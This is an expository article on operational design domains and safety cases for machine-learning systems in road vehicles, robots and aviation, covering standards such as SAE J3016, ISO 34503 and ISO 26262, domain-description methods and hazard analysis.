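# Operational design domains: how surroundings and human operators shape the safety case for machine-learning systems

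## Safety cases and the conditions they assume

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed an automated system to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. A safety case depends on the ODD because its argument holds only under the conditions it assumes. Engineers need to specify those conditions more carefully when part of the system is a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

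A company might install the same model for detecting people in camera images on a 100-kilogram warehouse robot that moves at one metre per second and on a 1,500-kilogram car in traffic that runs at 50 kilometres an hour. If the model fails for half a second to detect a person standing ahead, the robot rolls half a metre in that time, while the car travels about seven metres with nearly 3,000 times the robot's kinetic energy. The robot will probably bruise the person, though it could crush a foot or pin a worker against a shelf, while the car may well kill. A warehouse manager can also train staff to keep clear of the robot and close an aisle to visitors, but nobody can brief a child who runs out between parked cars. The model's accuracy score is the same for both machines and does not show whether either is safe.

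*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with a traffic-sign detector. If the detector misses a stop sign, the vehicle may enter a junction at speed when the safe response is to stop. On a motorway, where stopping is dangerous, a car may brake hard if the detector reads a sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place, because the sign applies only to traffic leaving at the next exit.

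### Hazard, risk and failure

Safety engineers use several everyday words in narrow senses. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. The UK's product-safety regulator, OPSS, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". For a moving machine, this can be a situation, such as a car closing on a pedestrian whom its software has not detected. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to the entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. The warehouse robot and the car therefore share a hazard, an undetected person in their path, but carry very different risks.

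A failure occurs when a part stops working as designed, as when a camera goes dead, but hazards can also arise without a failure. SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry, made this distinction for driver-support features in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016). Its definition of a system failure excludes temporary lapses caused by the inherent limits of such a feature's design. For example, a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten thousand may be working as its developers built it, with nothing to repair.

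Engineers also usually have to examine more than the model. A machine-learning component consists of a trained model and the processing around it, and engineers treat it as one part of a larger system. In the sign-reading example of Paterson and colleagues, software first evens out the light in each video frame, removes sensor noise and shrinks the image. The detector then draws boxes around objects and labels each box. Further software tracks the objects, combines them with information from other sensors and decides whether to brake. A wrong label can cause damage only through those later steps, and information from the other sensors may correct the error first.

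### Claims, context and evidence

The usual definition of a safety case includes the surroundings. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, cite a standard version, which requires the argument to show acceptable safety for a particular use in a particular operating environment. Paterson and colleagues note that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require such cases.

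A safety case contains an assurance argument, which is a chain of claims, reasons and evidence. Engineers often draw this argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines. In GSN, a claim is called a "goal". Engineers split goals into smaller ones until a piece of evidence, called a "solution", can support each one. A "strategy" explains how they split a goal. "Context" elements attach to goals and strategies and state the conditions under which they apply. Other elements record assumptions and justifications. One kind of arrow links a claim to its support, and another links it to its context.

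For the warehouse robot, the top goal might be that the robot is acceptably safe to carry parcels in a named building. Its context would be a description of that building, including the floor surface, the lighting, the robot's top speed and who may enter. The strategy might be to deal with each hazard in turn. One smaller goal would be that the robot stops before it reaches a person in its path, and its solution would be the results of braking and detection tests. If the context described a city street instead, the goals could keep their wording, but the evidence would no longer support them. Braking tests at walking pace on dry concrete show very little about how well a car stops in the rain.

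### What the operator used to supply

Conventional safety cases also have a context, but their writers could leave some of it out. Osborne and Hawkins explain in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that designers of traditional systems trusted a human to oversee the operation and react safely to unexpected events. Ryan and McDermid add that engineers can build physical parts for a stated temperature range, for example, and use a simple sensor to show when the machine has left it. Much of the rest is left to an operator, who understands the surroundings in broadly the same way as the designers did and can act when they change. For example, a crane driver who sees fog coming in stops lifting, even if the manual doesn't mention fog.

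This account somewhat overstates the reliability of operators, who get tired and distracted, but it does explain that they supplied the missing context. Without an operator, someone has to write down in advance what the operator would have noticed, or build a system that can detect it. Osborne and Hawkins conclude that designers of autonomous systems need more confidence, before operation begins, that they understand all the hazardous scenarios. They also concede that completely describing a complex, open environment could be intractable.

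A trained model does not reliably fill the gap because of how developers train it. In supervised learning, the most common method for this kind of work, developers collect *n* pairs of inputs and correct labels, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ). They assume that an unknown function *f* connects each input to its label, and they adjust the model until it computes a function *h* that approximates *f*. For a frame of high-definition video, *x* is a list of more than six million pixel values. The pairs need not include any record of the conditions in which they were collected. An image of a foggy street is another list of pixel values, and an ordinary classifier will give it one of its usual labels.

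Error rates can climb without warning even though the software is unchanged and no part of it has malfunctioned. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes distribution shift, a mismatch between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, so a model performs worse when the rare cases become frequent. This often happens when developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and then install it in a hospital that treats, for instance, many veterans or people from rural areas.

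An obvious remedy is to add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which compares the model's internal representation of a new object with its representations of known ones. The National Academies point out that this method is weak because deep networks learn only the features that their training task requires. One system for telling bears from dogs, for example, relied heavily on snow in the background. If a new object differs from the known ones in a way that never varied during training, its representation may look ordinary, and the detector will then fail to flag it. Checking directly whether a system is within its domain can also be unreliable. A car restricted to motorways in clear daytime weather can get its position from satellite navigation, but it may need computer vision to check for fog, and the vision software also makes errors.

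Ryan and McDermid argue that people describe a domain in terms of weather, road layouts and types of road user, while a model performs well within a region of numerical arrays, and the two boundaries need not coincide. For example, YOLO v5, a widely used object detector, labelled street art on a building as a bus. Fog is hard for people but may not be hard for a given model. More precise descriptions, and more tests based on them, could therefore produce false confidence. Ryan and McDermid would rather probe the model to find out where it works, although they are unsure how feasible this is. Their own procedure still begins with a domain description written by humans, so their objection is a reason not to trust such a description too far, rather than a reason to do without one.

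### Where the operational design domain came from

The term "operational design domain" comes from road vehicles. SAE International first issued J3016, its standard on the vocabulary of driving automation, in January 2014. That edition used "driving mode" for a type of operation, such as merging onto an expressway or driving slowly in a traffic jam. The September 2016 edition replaced "driving mode" with "operational design domain" for many of these uses. SAE International later explained that the older term was imprecise and excluded many of the relevant conditions.

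SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle for use only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

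The U.S. Department of Transportation took up the idea at once, including the ODD in the 15-point safety assessment for automated vehicles in its September 2016 policy. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, made it one of 12 safety elements in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. This guidance encouraged companies to document at least the road types, geographic area, speed range and environmental conditions for each system, along with any other constraints. Outside those limits the vehicle should move to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. The guidance was voluntary and had no enforcement mechanism, and J3016 imposes no requirements either.

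Each manufacturer thus draws its own boundary. Technical limits determine much of it. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* gives the examples of a camera that works poorly in low, bright sunlight and ice that lengthens the stopping distance. If a developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions, the remedy may be to narrow them. NHTSA saw an advantage in letting companies choose their own domains, since they can start in a confined one where driving is simpler. Commercial motives can also shape the boundary, and SAE International mentions revenue potential.

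An ODD does not record what the people in the vehicle are supposed to do. For that, J3016 has levels of driving automation, and three of them matter most here:

- At level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over immediately whenever necessary.
- At level 3 an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active, watches the road, and a user who must stay ready takes over when the system requests it or the vehicle has an evident fault.
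- At level 4 the ADS watches the road and, if it cannot continue and nobody takes over, brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself.

A higher level does not imply a harder driving problem. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, and a level 3 system on open roads in bad weather needs far more capable technology. An accurate description of a feature at any of these levels must give both its level and its ODD. The level also determines whether the driver or the system must notice that conditions have changed. At level 2, the driver decides whether the feature should be on. Systems at levels 3 and 4 must monitor and enforce the limits of their own domains, which again raises the difficulty of detecting those limits.

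The J3016 levels describe the manufacturer's design intent, regardless of what people do in practice. Under J3016, a level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the user who should be ready to take over. A safety case that relies on level 3 therefore includes the assumption that users will stay ready to take over, and this assumption needs evidence like any other.

The same caution applies to the ODD. SAE International defines it as the conditions a system was built for, which does not establish that the system is safe in them. Other writers blur this distinction. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions, ranging from everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road to the domain over which it can operate safely, and they doubt that anyone can trust the concept while such differences persist. They prefer a broader term for autonomous systems of every kind, the operational domain model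 (ODM), which covers the elements of the surroundings that a system may have to interact with safely. Engineers have several formats for describing these elements.

The University of York bases its guidance on this broader model. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, version 1.1, July 2026) provides a process and reusable argument patterns for building the safety case of a whole autonomous system before it enters service. Its companion AMLAS, a six-stage method set out by Paterson and colleagues, does the same for each machine-learning component. AMLAS deals mainly with models that developers train on labelled data before deployment, and largely excludes large language models.

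## How the operating conditions are described

An ODD for a road vehicle is typically a list of attributes, each with the values the system can handle. The International Organization for Standardization's *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503, provides a common list and rules for using it.

### A taxonomy for road vehicles

The standard sorts attributes into three groups. Scenery elements, such as roads, junctions, signs and lane markings, have a fixed position. A bridge that opens for ships is also scenery, because it stays in the same location when its state changes. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, lighting and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

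Each attribute divides into more specific ones, and developers decide how specific to be. A broad term includes everything under it, so a developer who writes only "rainfall" has included cloudbursts. If the vehicle can handle only light rain (below 2.5 millimetres an hour, in the standard's example), the developer has to say so. Naming a zone likewise includes everything inside it that the developer does not explicitly exclude.

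A short ODD for an imaginary shuttle on a university campus might look like this. The attributes follow the ISO taxonomy, and the values are invented.

| Group | Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | Campus, inside a mapped boundary | Delivery yard |
| Scenery | Road type | Local roads, space shared with pedestrians | All others |
| Scenery | Slope | Up to 6% | Steeper |
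| Scenery | Junctions | T-junctions | Roundabouts |
| Scenery | Temporary structures | None | Roadworks |
| Environment | Rain | None, or below 2.5 mm/h | Heavier rain |
| Environment | Snow | None | Falling or lying snow |
| Environment | Light | Daylight | Dusk and night |
| Environment | Connectivity | Working link to the control room | Link lost for over 5 seconds |
| Dynamic | Road users | Adults, children, cyclists, cars, vans | Horses, trams |
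| Dynamic | Shuttle speed | Up to 20 km/h without rain, 14 km/h in rain | Faster |

The speed row depends on the rain row. ISO requires developers to define such dependencies and gives the example of a vehicle limited to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. The shuttle's braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. If a wet road halves *a*, the shuttle must divide its speed by √2 to keep the same braking distance, slowing from 20 km/h to about 14 km/h.

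The row is still wrong because the table lets the shuttle go back to 20 km/h after the rain stops, while the road is still wet. The limit should depend on the road surface, which is a separate attribute in the taxonomy. Mistakes like this are easy to make because every row looks sensible when read alone.

The campus may also have thunderstorms and dark winter afternoons. ISO calls the conditions at the place of deployment the target operational domain, and the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the current operational domain. If the target domain extends beyond the ODD, the developer needs a way to keep the vehicle safe. The standard is not quite consistent about whether the target domain or the ODD should be larger. In one passage, the target domain is often larger; in another, the ODD of any system operating there should cover all of it. The first passage probably describes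 practice, and the second what a city buying a shuttle service would want.

ISO leaves the role of a driver or dispatcher out of the operational design domain (ODD), though it wants drivers and dispatchers to be able to understand the ODD's limits. It also sets no monitoring requirements or basic test procedures for the ODD's attributes.

### Capabilities, domain and scenarios

In the University of York's SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues describe the operating context in three parts: the system's autonomous capabilities, its operational domain model (ODM) and its operating scenarios.

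Autonomous capabilities are the tasks the machine does by itself. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries small packages around an office but cannot load or unload them. The safety of loading then depends on a person, and the description should make that division clear. The capabilities and the ODM also have to fit each other, so engineers usually revise them together.

The ODM describes the surroundings in which the robot uses those capabilities. It comes with a stronger claim than SAE International's ODD, because developers must be able to show that the system is acceptably safe throughout the ODM.

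An operating scenario is a sequence of actions and events within that domain, while a "scene" is a snapshot. Ordinary elements of the office robot's ODM, such as corridors, right-angled corners and employees, can combine into a dangerous scenario. For example, the robot and an employee might approach the same corner from opposite sides, unable to see each other. Engineers can check their scenarios through expert review, simulation and records from systems in service, although Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for an urban street.

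### How much detail to include

The ODM must also describe its elements in enough detail. For the office robot, "wall" is too coarse. A lidar, which measures distance with reflected laser light, may not detect a glass wall, so the ODM needs to state what walls and doors are made of. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the ODM needs to distinguish children from adults, because a child may be hidden behind a bench or run out without looking.

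Hawkins and colleagues warn that too much detail makes the analysis intractable. If *k* attributes have *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ possible values, the number of combinations is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ.

With three values for each attribute, this gives:

- 5 attributes: 243 combinations
- 10 attributes: 59,049 combinations
- 20 attributes: 3,486,784,401 combinations

A simulator that ran one combination per second would finish the ten-attribute set in about 16 hours and the twenty-attribute set in about 110 years. Splitting "people" into adults and children gives the road-user attribute four values instead of three, which raises the number of combinations by only a third. Adding wall material as a new attribute with three values triples the number.

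Many of these combinations are impossible, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, and testers can drop them. They can also cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. Twenty attributes with three values each have 1,710 such pairs, and since a single test covers 190 of them, a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. But a hazard that requires a child, low sun and a wet road together could then go untested. Engineers therefore still have to judge which details matter, which requires knowing both the sensors and the hazards.

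### Aviation's separate levels

Aviation engineers divide the description according to the layers of the system, and they use some of the same terms differently. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain the scheme of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which has three levels:

- The concept of operations describes the users, their tasks and how they share the work with the system. It includes scenarios in which the system is outside its designed conditions.
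- The operational domain (OD) states the conditions for the whole system.
- The ODD states the conditions for the machine-learning component alone.

A car maker's ODD therefore corresponds to an aircraft maker's OD. Engineers who move between the two industries could easily mistake a description of a whole vehicle for a description of one component, or the reverse.

The component's ODD needs more detail because developers use it to collect training data. Werner and colleagues write both domains as tables, with columns for attributes, values and whether each value is included or excluded. For the component, they add columns for the distribution of the data and the sensor that produces them. Developers need the distribution because they could not detect distribution shift from a range of values alone. For example, two aircraft may both stay between sea level and 40,000 feet, but if one mostly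 cruises and the other mostly flies short hops, a model trained on data from the first may do badly on the second.

Developers also have to list conditions that no sensor measures directly, such as fog in a camera image, because otherwise nobody will know to collect foggy images.

EASA's guidance on these domains was not yet binding in autumn 2026. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI in March 2024, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The draft, which was open for comment until 12 August, adds methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems whose human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

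Public comments on the proposed specifications closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, has been preparing ED-324, a standard on developing and certifying products that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and the target publication date is 31 December 2026. Developers know what EASA wants them to define, including which OD parameter each ODD parameter comes from, but Werner and colleagues found no official guidance on tools or methods for defining it.

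### Sorting the data

Some of the thinking behind ED-324 appeared three years earlier in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023), which proposed describing a component's domain by the data it might receive. The paper's parameters cover the environment, the aircraft's operation and the health of the system, such as whether the component must cope with a failed sensor.

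They illustrated the method with a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. They gave speed as a Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the local speed of sound. A machine-learning component for take-off has a domain that runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers in the example have too little data from below sea level to train a model there, so they give the model a smaller domain that starts at 0 feet. Kaakai and colleagues sort the possible inputs into six categories, which look like this for the model:

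| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | An outlier that a data error has moved inside | The same point, recorded at 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the domain only because the description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, with air temperature left out |

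An input's category depends on whether it is judged at the level of the model or of the component around it. A take-off at Mach 0.4 from 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the component. The component must therefore recognise this input and handle it without passing it to the model. Some corner cases cannot occur, such as Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high.

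The boundary may also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the developers must exclude them or extend the domain to Mach 0.5. The developers may discover this only when an airline starts using the system for cargo.

Novelties are the hardest inputs to deal with. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number cannot account for the temperature difference, and it may give a response suited to the wrong day. In the example, it treats a point at Mach 0.3 as if it were at Mach 0.225. This 25% difference exaggerates the effect, since air 30 °C warmer than standard at 14,000 feet lowers the Mach number by only about 5%. Still, a monitor that checks only the listed parameters will not catch the problem. Kaakai and colleagues note that if developers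 could detect a novelty during operation, they would already have included the missing parameter.

An independent altimeter might catch the inlier in the table, and a check on the model's outputs might catch a novelty that leads to an absurd command. Otherwise, the remedy is a thorough search for relevant parameters before training. Support for the scheme comes from agreement among specialists on a standards committee. Kaakai and colleagues report that practitioners are applying it to collision avoidance, flight termination and the spacing of landing aircraft, but do not measure whether it helps find missing parameters.

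### Experts, formal languages and recorded data

Experts write most domain descriptions by hand, using a taxonomy such as ISO's as a checklist. A major advantage is that they can exclude a dangerous condition before anyone has encountered it, but they can also leave out a parameter or miss how two parameters interact. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain.

Werner and colleagues tested their tables on PYCASX, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others for the same task. The extra detail is weak evidence for the method, because a detailed ODD may still omit an important attribute. The tables also assume that anything unlisted has no effect on the system. Developers have to check that assumption separately, and they won't check a condition, such as hail, that nobody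 thought of.

A machine-readable language can catch some of the errors people make when filling in such tables. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote part of the ISO taxonomy as templates in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuring software. A template fixes the type and range of each value. In one example, lane width must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and defaults to 2.7. The direction of travel has no default, so the developer must choose left or right. When Skoglund and colleagues entered a speed limit of 31 in a template with a maximum of 30, the software rejected the description and pointed to the line that set the limit.

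Pkl can also express dependencies, such as a minimum lane width that applies only if trucks are present, but someone has to know the dependency and write it down. Skoglund and colleagues use a restrictive definition, in which only listed conditions belong to the ODD. This handles forgotten conditions more safely than a permissive definition, which includes everything the developer does not exclude. If the developer forgets hail, the restrictive definition leaves it outside the domain, although the vehicle still needs some way to notice it.

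Skoglund and colleagues assessed their work on one automotive example against eight criteria of their own, and judged that it met five and partly met the other three, which concerned readability, traceability and support for testing. Pkl has no built-in version history, and a person still has to translate the ISO terms into code without changing their meaning. They call the result a proof of concept that may contain errors. Even a perfect version would check only that a description obeys its template, so it would accept a speed limit of 30 on a road where the highest safe speed is 15.

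Recorded data can reveal dependencies that nobody wrote down. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point **x**ᵢ whose coordinates are the parameter values, such as altitude and climb rate. They then give every possible condition **x** a score for its closeness to that point:

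αᵢ(**x**) = exp(−½ (**x** − **x**ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (**x** − **x**ᵢ)).

The score is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ determines how quickly it falls, and the method calculates this matrix from the spacing of the data, so that an isolated record has little influence on its surroundings. The individual scores combine into an overall score:

α(**x**) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(**x**)).

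If two recorded points give a condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the scores from all other points are negligible, the overall score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if this score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues used held-out records to set the threshold so that it should reject at most a chosen share of similar new records. Developers can also supply points known to lie outside the ODD, and the method then shrinks the influence of nearby records until those points have low scores.

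Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes and on preliminary versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The aviation data contained 622,110 observed states for the vertical part of the system and 385,925 for the horizontal part. Because they already knew the correct domain for each part, they could check the result on a million sample conditions. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain. If it had accepted every sample, the figure would have been 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part.

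The method also rejected many valid conditions. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 10% of new records similar to the old ones, but the method rejected 41% of the valid samples for the vertical part and 54% for the horizontal part. The recorded flights did not cover large regions of the domain. An operator who adopted this ODD would have few false assurances but would have to stop the system often or collect much more data.

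In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues tested how well the method follows dependencies by removing one region from the vertical domain and checking whether the resulting description left it out. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 55% of test points from the missing region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it also had examples from that region marked as outside. It was less reliable on an artificial domain with five parameters and sparse data, where the region it produced depended heavily on how widely each record's influence spread.

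The method cannot recover a parameter that nobody recorded, so air temperature would be missing from this description too. Christensen and colleagues did not test it on mislabelled data or on conditions that changed after development. They present it as a supplement to expert work, partly because data show where a system has operated, not where it was safe. If the campus shuttle had driven too fast in the rain for a year without hitting anyone, an ODD derived from its data would include those speeds in rain.

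## How the setting turns a decision into a hazard

Once engineers have written down the operating conditions, they can work out what might go wrong in them. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a humanoid robot that assists residents of a retirement home and a physically identical one that works in a factory. The two robots have different hazards and need different safeguards, so engineers cannot find the hazards just by listing the robot's parts and how each could fail.

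### From a decision to a hazardous scenario

In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues describe every hazardous scenario in three parts: what the system is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings, and the decision it makes. For example, a car is approaching a roundabout, a cyclist is on the roundabout to the car's right, and the car enters. Entering an empty roundabout would be normal driving, and the cyclist would be in no danger if the car waited.

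Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) set out an earlier version of this method in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*. They use a similar roundabout to explain which parts of the surroundings are relevant. A pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind the vehicle is irrelevant because that person does not affect whether the vehicle should enter the roundabout.

Engineers following SACE build up these descriptions in four steps:

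1. They list everything in the ODM with which the system may interact. This includes people and things that have no part in its task, such as visitors who happen to be in the corridor.
2. They break each operating scenario into steps and mark two kinds of point. At an understanding point, the system needs the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an obstacle is in its path. At a decision point, it has to choose what to do.
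3. For each decision point, they combine the possible real states of the surroundings, the states that the system may have registered (its "belief state") and the options open to it.
4. They judge the outcome of each combination.

Someone independent then reviews the results, or the engineers run simulations to look for scenarios they have missed.

### The office robot

Hawkins and colleagues work through these steps for a robot that is following a planned path through a building. An object may or may not be in the path, the robot may or may not register one, and it has four options, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations. They give outcomes for nine:

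| Robot's decision | Object present and detected | Object present but missed | Path clear, and registered as clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | Collision | Collision | Safe |
| Continue more slowly | Less severe collision | Less severe collision | Not given |
| Change path | Safe | Not possible | Not given |
| Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction | Not given |

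Slowing down does not prevent a collision here because the object stays where it is. Stopping prevents one but leaves the robot in a corridor, where it could trip someone or block an escape route during a fire. Osborne and colleagues had rated stopping as "safe but inefficient" in a similar table for delivery robots. Either rating could be right, depending on whether the robot stops in a wide atrium or a narrow passage, so the ODM should include corridor width.

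The two tables also differ on whether the robot can steer around an object it has failed to detect. Hawkins and colleagues call this impossible because the robot would have no reason to steer away. Osborne and colleagues call a comparable case safe but based on a wrong understanding. A robot could turn for another reason and avoid the object by luck, and a tester who counted that as a success would overestimate how well the robot detects objects.

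Four of the seven missing combinations are false alarms, in which the path is clear but the robot registers an object. Osborne and colleagues include false alarms in their table and rate a sudden stop for a nonexistent blind corner as potentially unsafe. A car that stops for a nonexistent cyclist may be hit from behind, although Hawkins and colleagues expect this to do less harm than hitting a real cyclist.

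### Why a false belief is a cause

Hawkins and colleagues include the robot's belief in their analysis but leave it out of the final description of a hazardous scenario, because they regard it as a possible cause of the failure. The robot may run into a box because it missed the box, or because it detected the box and then chose badly. Both cases are the same hazardous scenario, in which the robot is following its path, a box is in the way, and the robot keeps going. Leaving out the beliefs reduces the six dangerous cells in the table to three scenarios.

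A requirement to avoid the box covers failures both in detecting it and in choosing a path around it. If engineers instead defined the hazard as "the robot fails to detect the box", they might improve the detector and consider the problem solved, even though the software that chooses the path could still drive the robot into a box it had detected.

Engineers need to consider the robot's beliefs about its surroundings again when they choose safeguards. Osborne and colleagues required their robots to slow to 0.25 metres per second and give audible and visible warnings at blind corners, but a robot can't follow these rules at a corner it hasn't registered. They therefore also required the building's management system to enforce lower speeds near blind corners. That system only covers permanent corners, and a bag left against a desk can create a temporary one. The robot must then detect that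 something is blocking its view, for instance with a depth camera.

Osborne and colleagues applied their method to delivery robots in a three-storey university building and derived 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building's management system. For comparison, they ran a full hazard and operability study, in which analysts apply standard guide words for deviations to every step of a process. It produced 834 lines of analysis but no further requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that the new method saves work, though only for one type of robot in a building its developers could control. It is weaker evidence that the hazard list was complete, because both analyses used the same diagrams of the robots' tasks and could have missed anything the diagrams left out.

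### Changing only the surroundings

Suppose the robot fails to detect a person in its path and continues at full speed. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that an adult might get a bruise or a cut, while a small child might suffer broken bones.

A wet floor matters when the robot does detect the person and brakes. If it is moving at 1 metre per second and can slow by 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 0.33 metres to stop. It will therefore stop just in time if it starts braking 0.4 metres away. If water reduces the deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot reaches the person at

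√(1² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.77 metres per second.

These figures are invented, but they show that the "stop and wait" row in the table depends on an assumption about the floor. On a wet floor, a correct detection followed by a sensible decision can still end in a collision.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Severity alone does not show how much effort a hazard deserves. Under ISO 26262, the main standard on electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, engineers rate three things:

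- **Severity** is the extent of the injuries, from S1 (light or moderate) to S3 (life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal).
- **Exposure** is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability).
- **Controllability** is how well the driver or other people can avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C1 (simple) to C3 (difficult or impossible).

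The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. A hazard that falls below A is rated "QM", for quality management, and needs no special safety measures under the standard. A 2018 NHTSA analysis of lane-centring systems reprints the lookup table, and adding the three class numbers reproduces all of it. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

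Exposure measures how often a car is in a driving situation, not how often a fault occurs. Driving on fast main roads has an exposure of E4 when it takes up more than a tenth of a car's operating time, even if the steering software almost never fails. Engineers therefore cannot use an ASIL as a limit on a model's error rate and have to derive that limit separately.

In NHTSA's analysis, a hazard's rating can depend heavily on whether the driver is paying attention. In one event, a car travelling at between 100 and 130 km/h on a divided highway leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle because its level 2 lane-centring system steers too little. The severity is S3 and the exposure is E4. If the driver is not paying attention, the controllability is C3 and the three numbers add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. With an attentive driver, NHTSA rates the same hazard ASIL B, which corresponds to C1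 at that severity and exposure.

However, an attentive driver does not help with every hazard. When the system steers too much, NHTSA assigns D at every level of automation, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves too little time to correct it. NHTSA found no clear guidance on controllability for level 4 and 5 vehicles, which may have no steering wheel, and assumed C3.

Changing the place can have as large an effect. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) rated a system that uses sensors installed in the building to move driverless delivery vans around a depot. At 10 to 25 miles per hour, the requirement that those sensors detect obstacles is rated ASIL C if pedestrians can walk anywhere, but ASIL A if the depot restricts access to the vehicles' areas. If the vans also stay below 10 miles per hour, the rating falls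 to QM. Access restrictions and a speed limit can therefore replace a good deal of engineering, provided that people respect them.

A design can get a low rating without anyone checking its other assumptions. Pandey and colleagues let a van continue for up to three seconds after it loses contact with the building. They reason that at 15 miles per hour it travels 10 metres in that time, and that its own sensors have a range of 10 metres. It actually travels about 20 metres.

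When nobody is in the vehicle, controllability depends on the people around it. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, analysed a truck that follows roadworks crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways at no more than 12 km/h. They rated obstacle detection QM because people can generally avoid such a slow truck. An injured person lying beside a broken-down car may not be able to.

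The same truck would be much more dangerous if it strayed into the motorway's right-hand lane, and the requirement to stay on the hard shoulder was at first rated D, the highest level. Stolte and colleagues then limited how sharply the truck could steer, so that any drift into the lane would be slow and give other drivers more time to react. This lowered the requirement to B, but the steering limit itself now had to meet D. They had also planned to let the truck use the right-hand lane to pass obstacles, but dropped the idea because it was too difficult for the project's resources.

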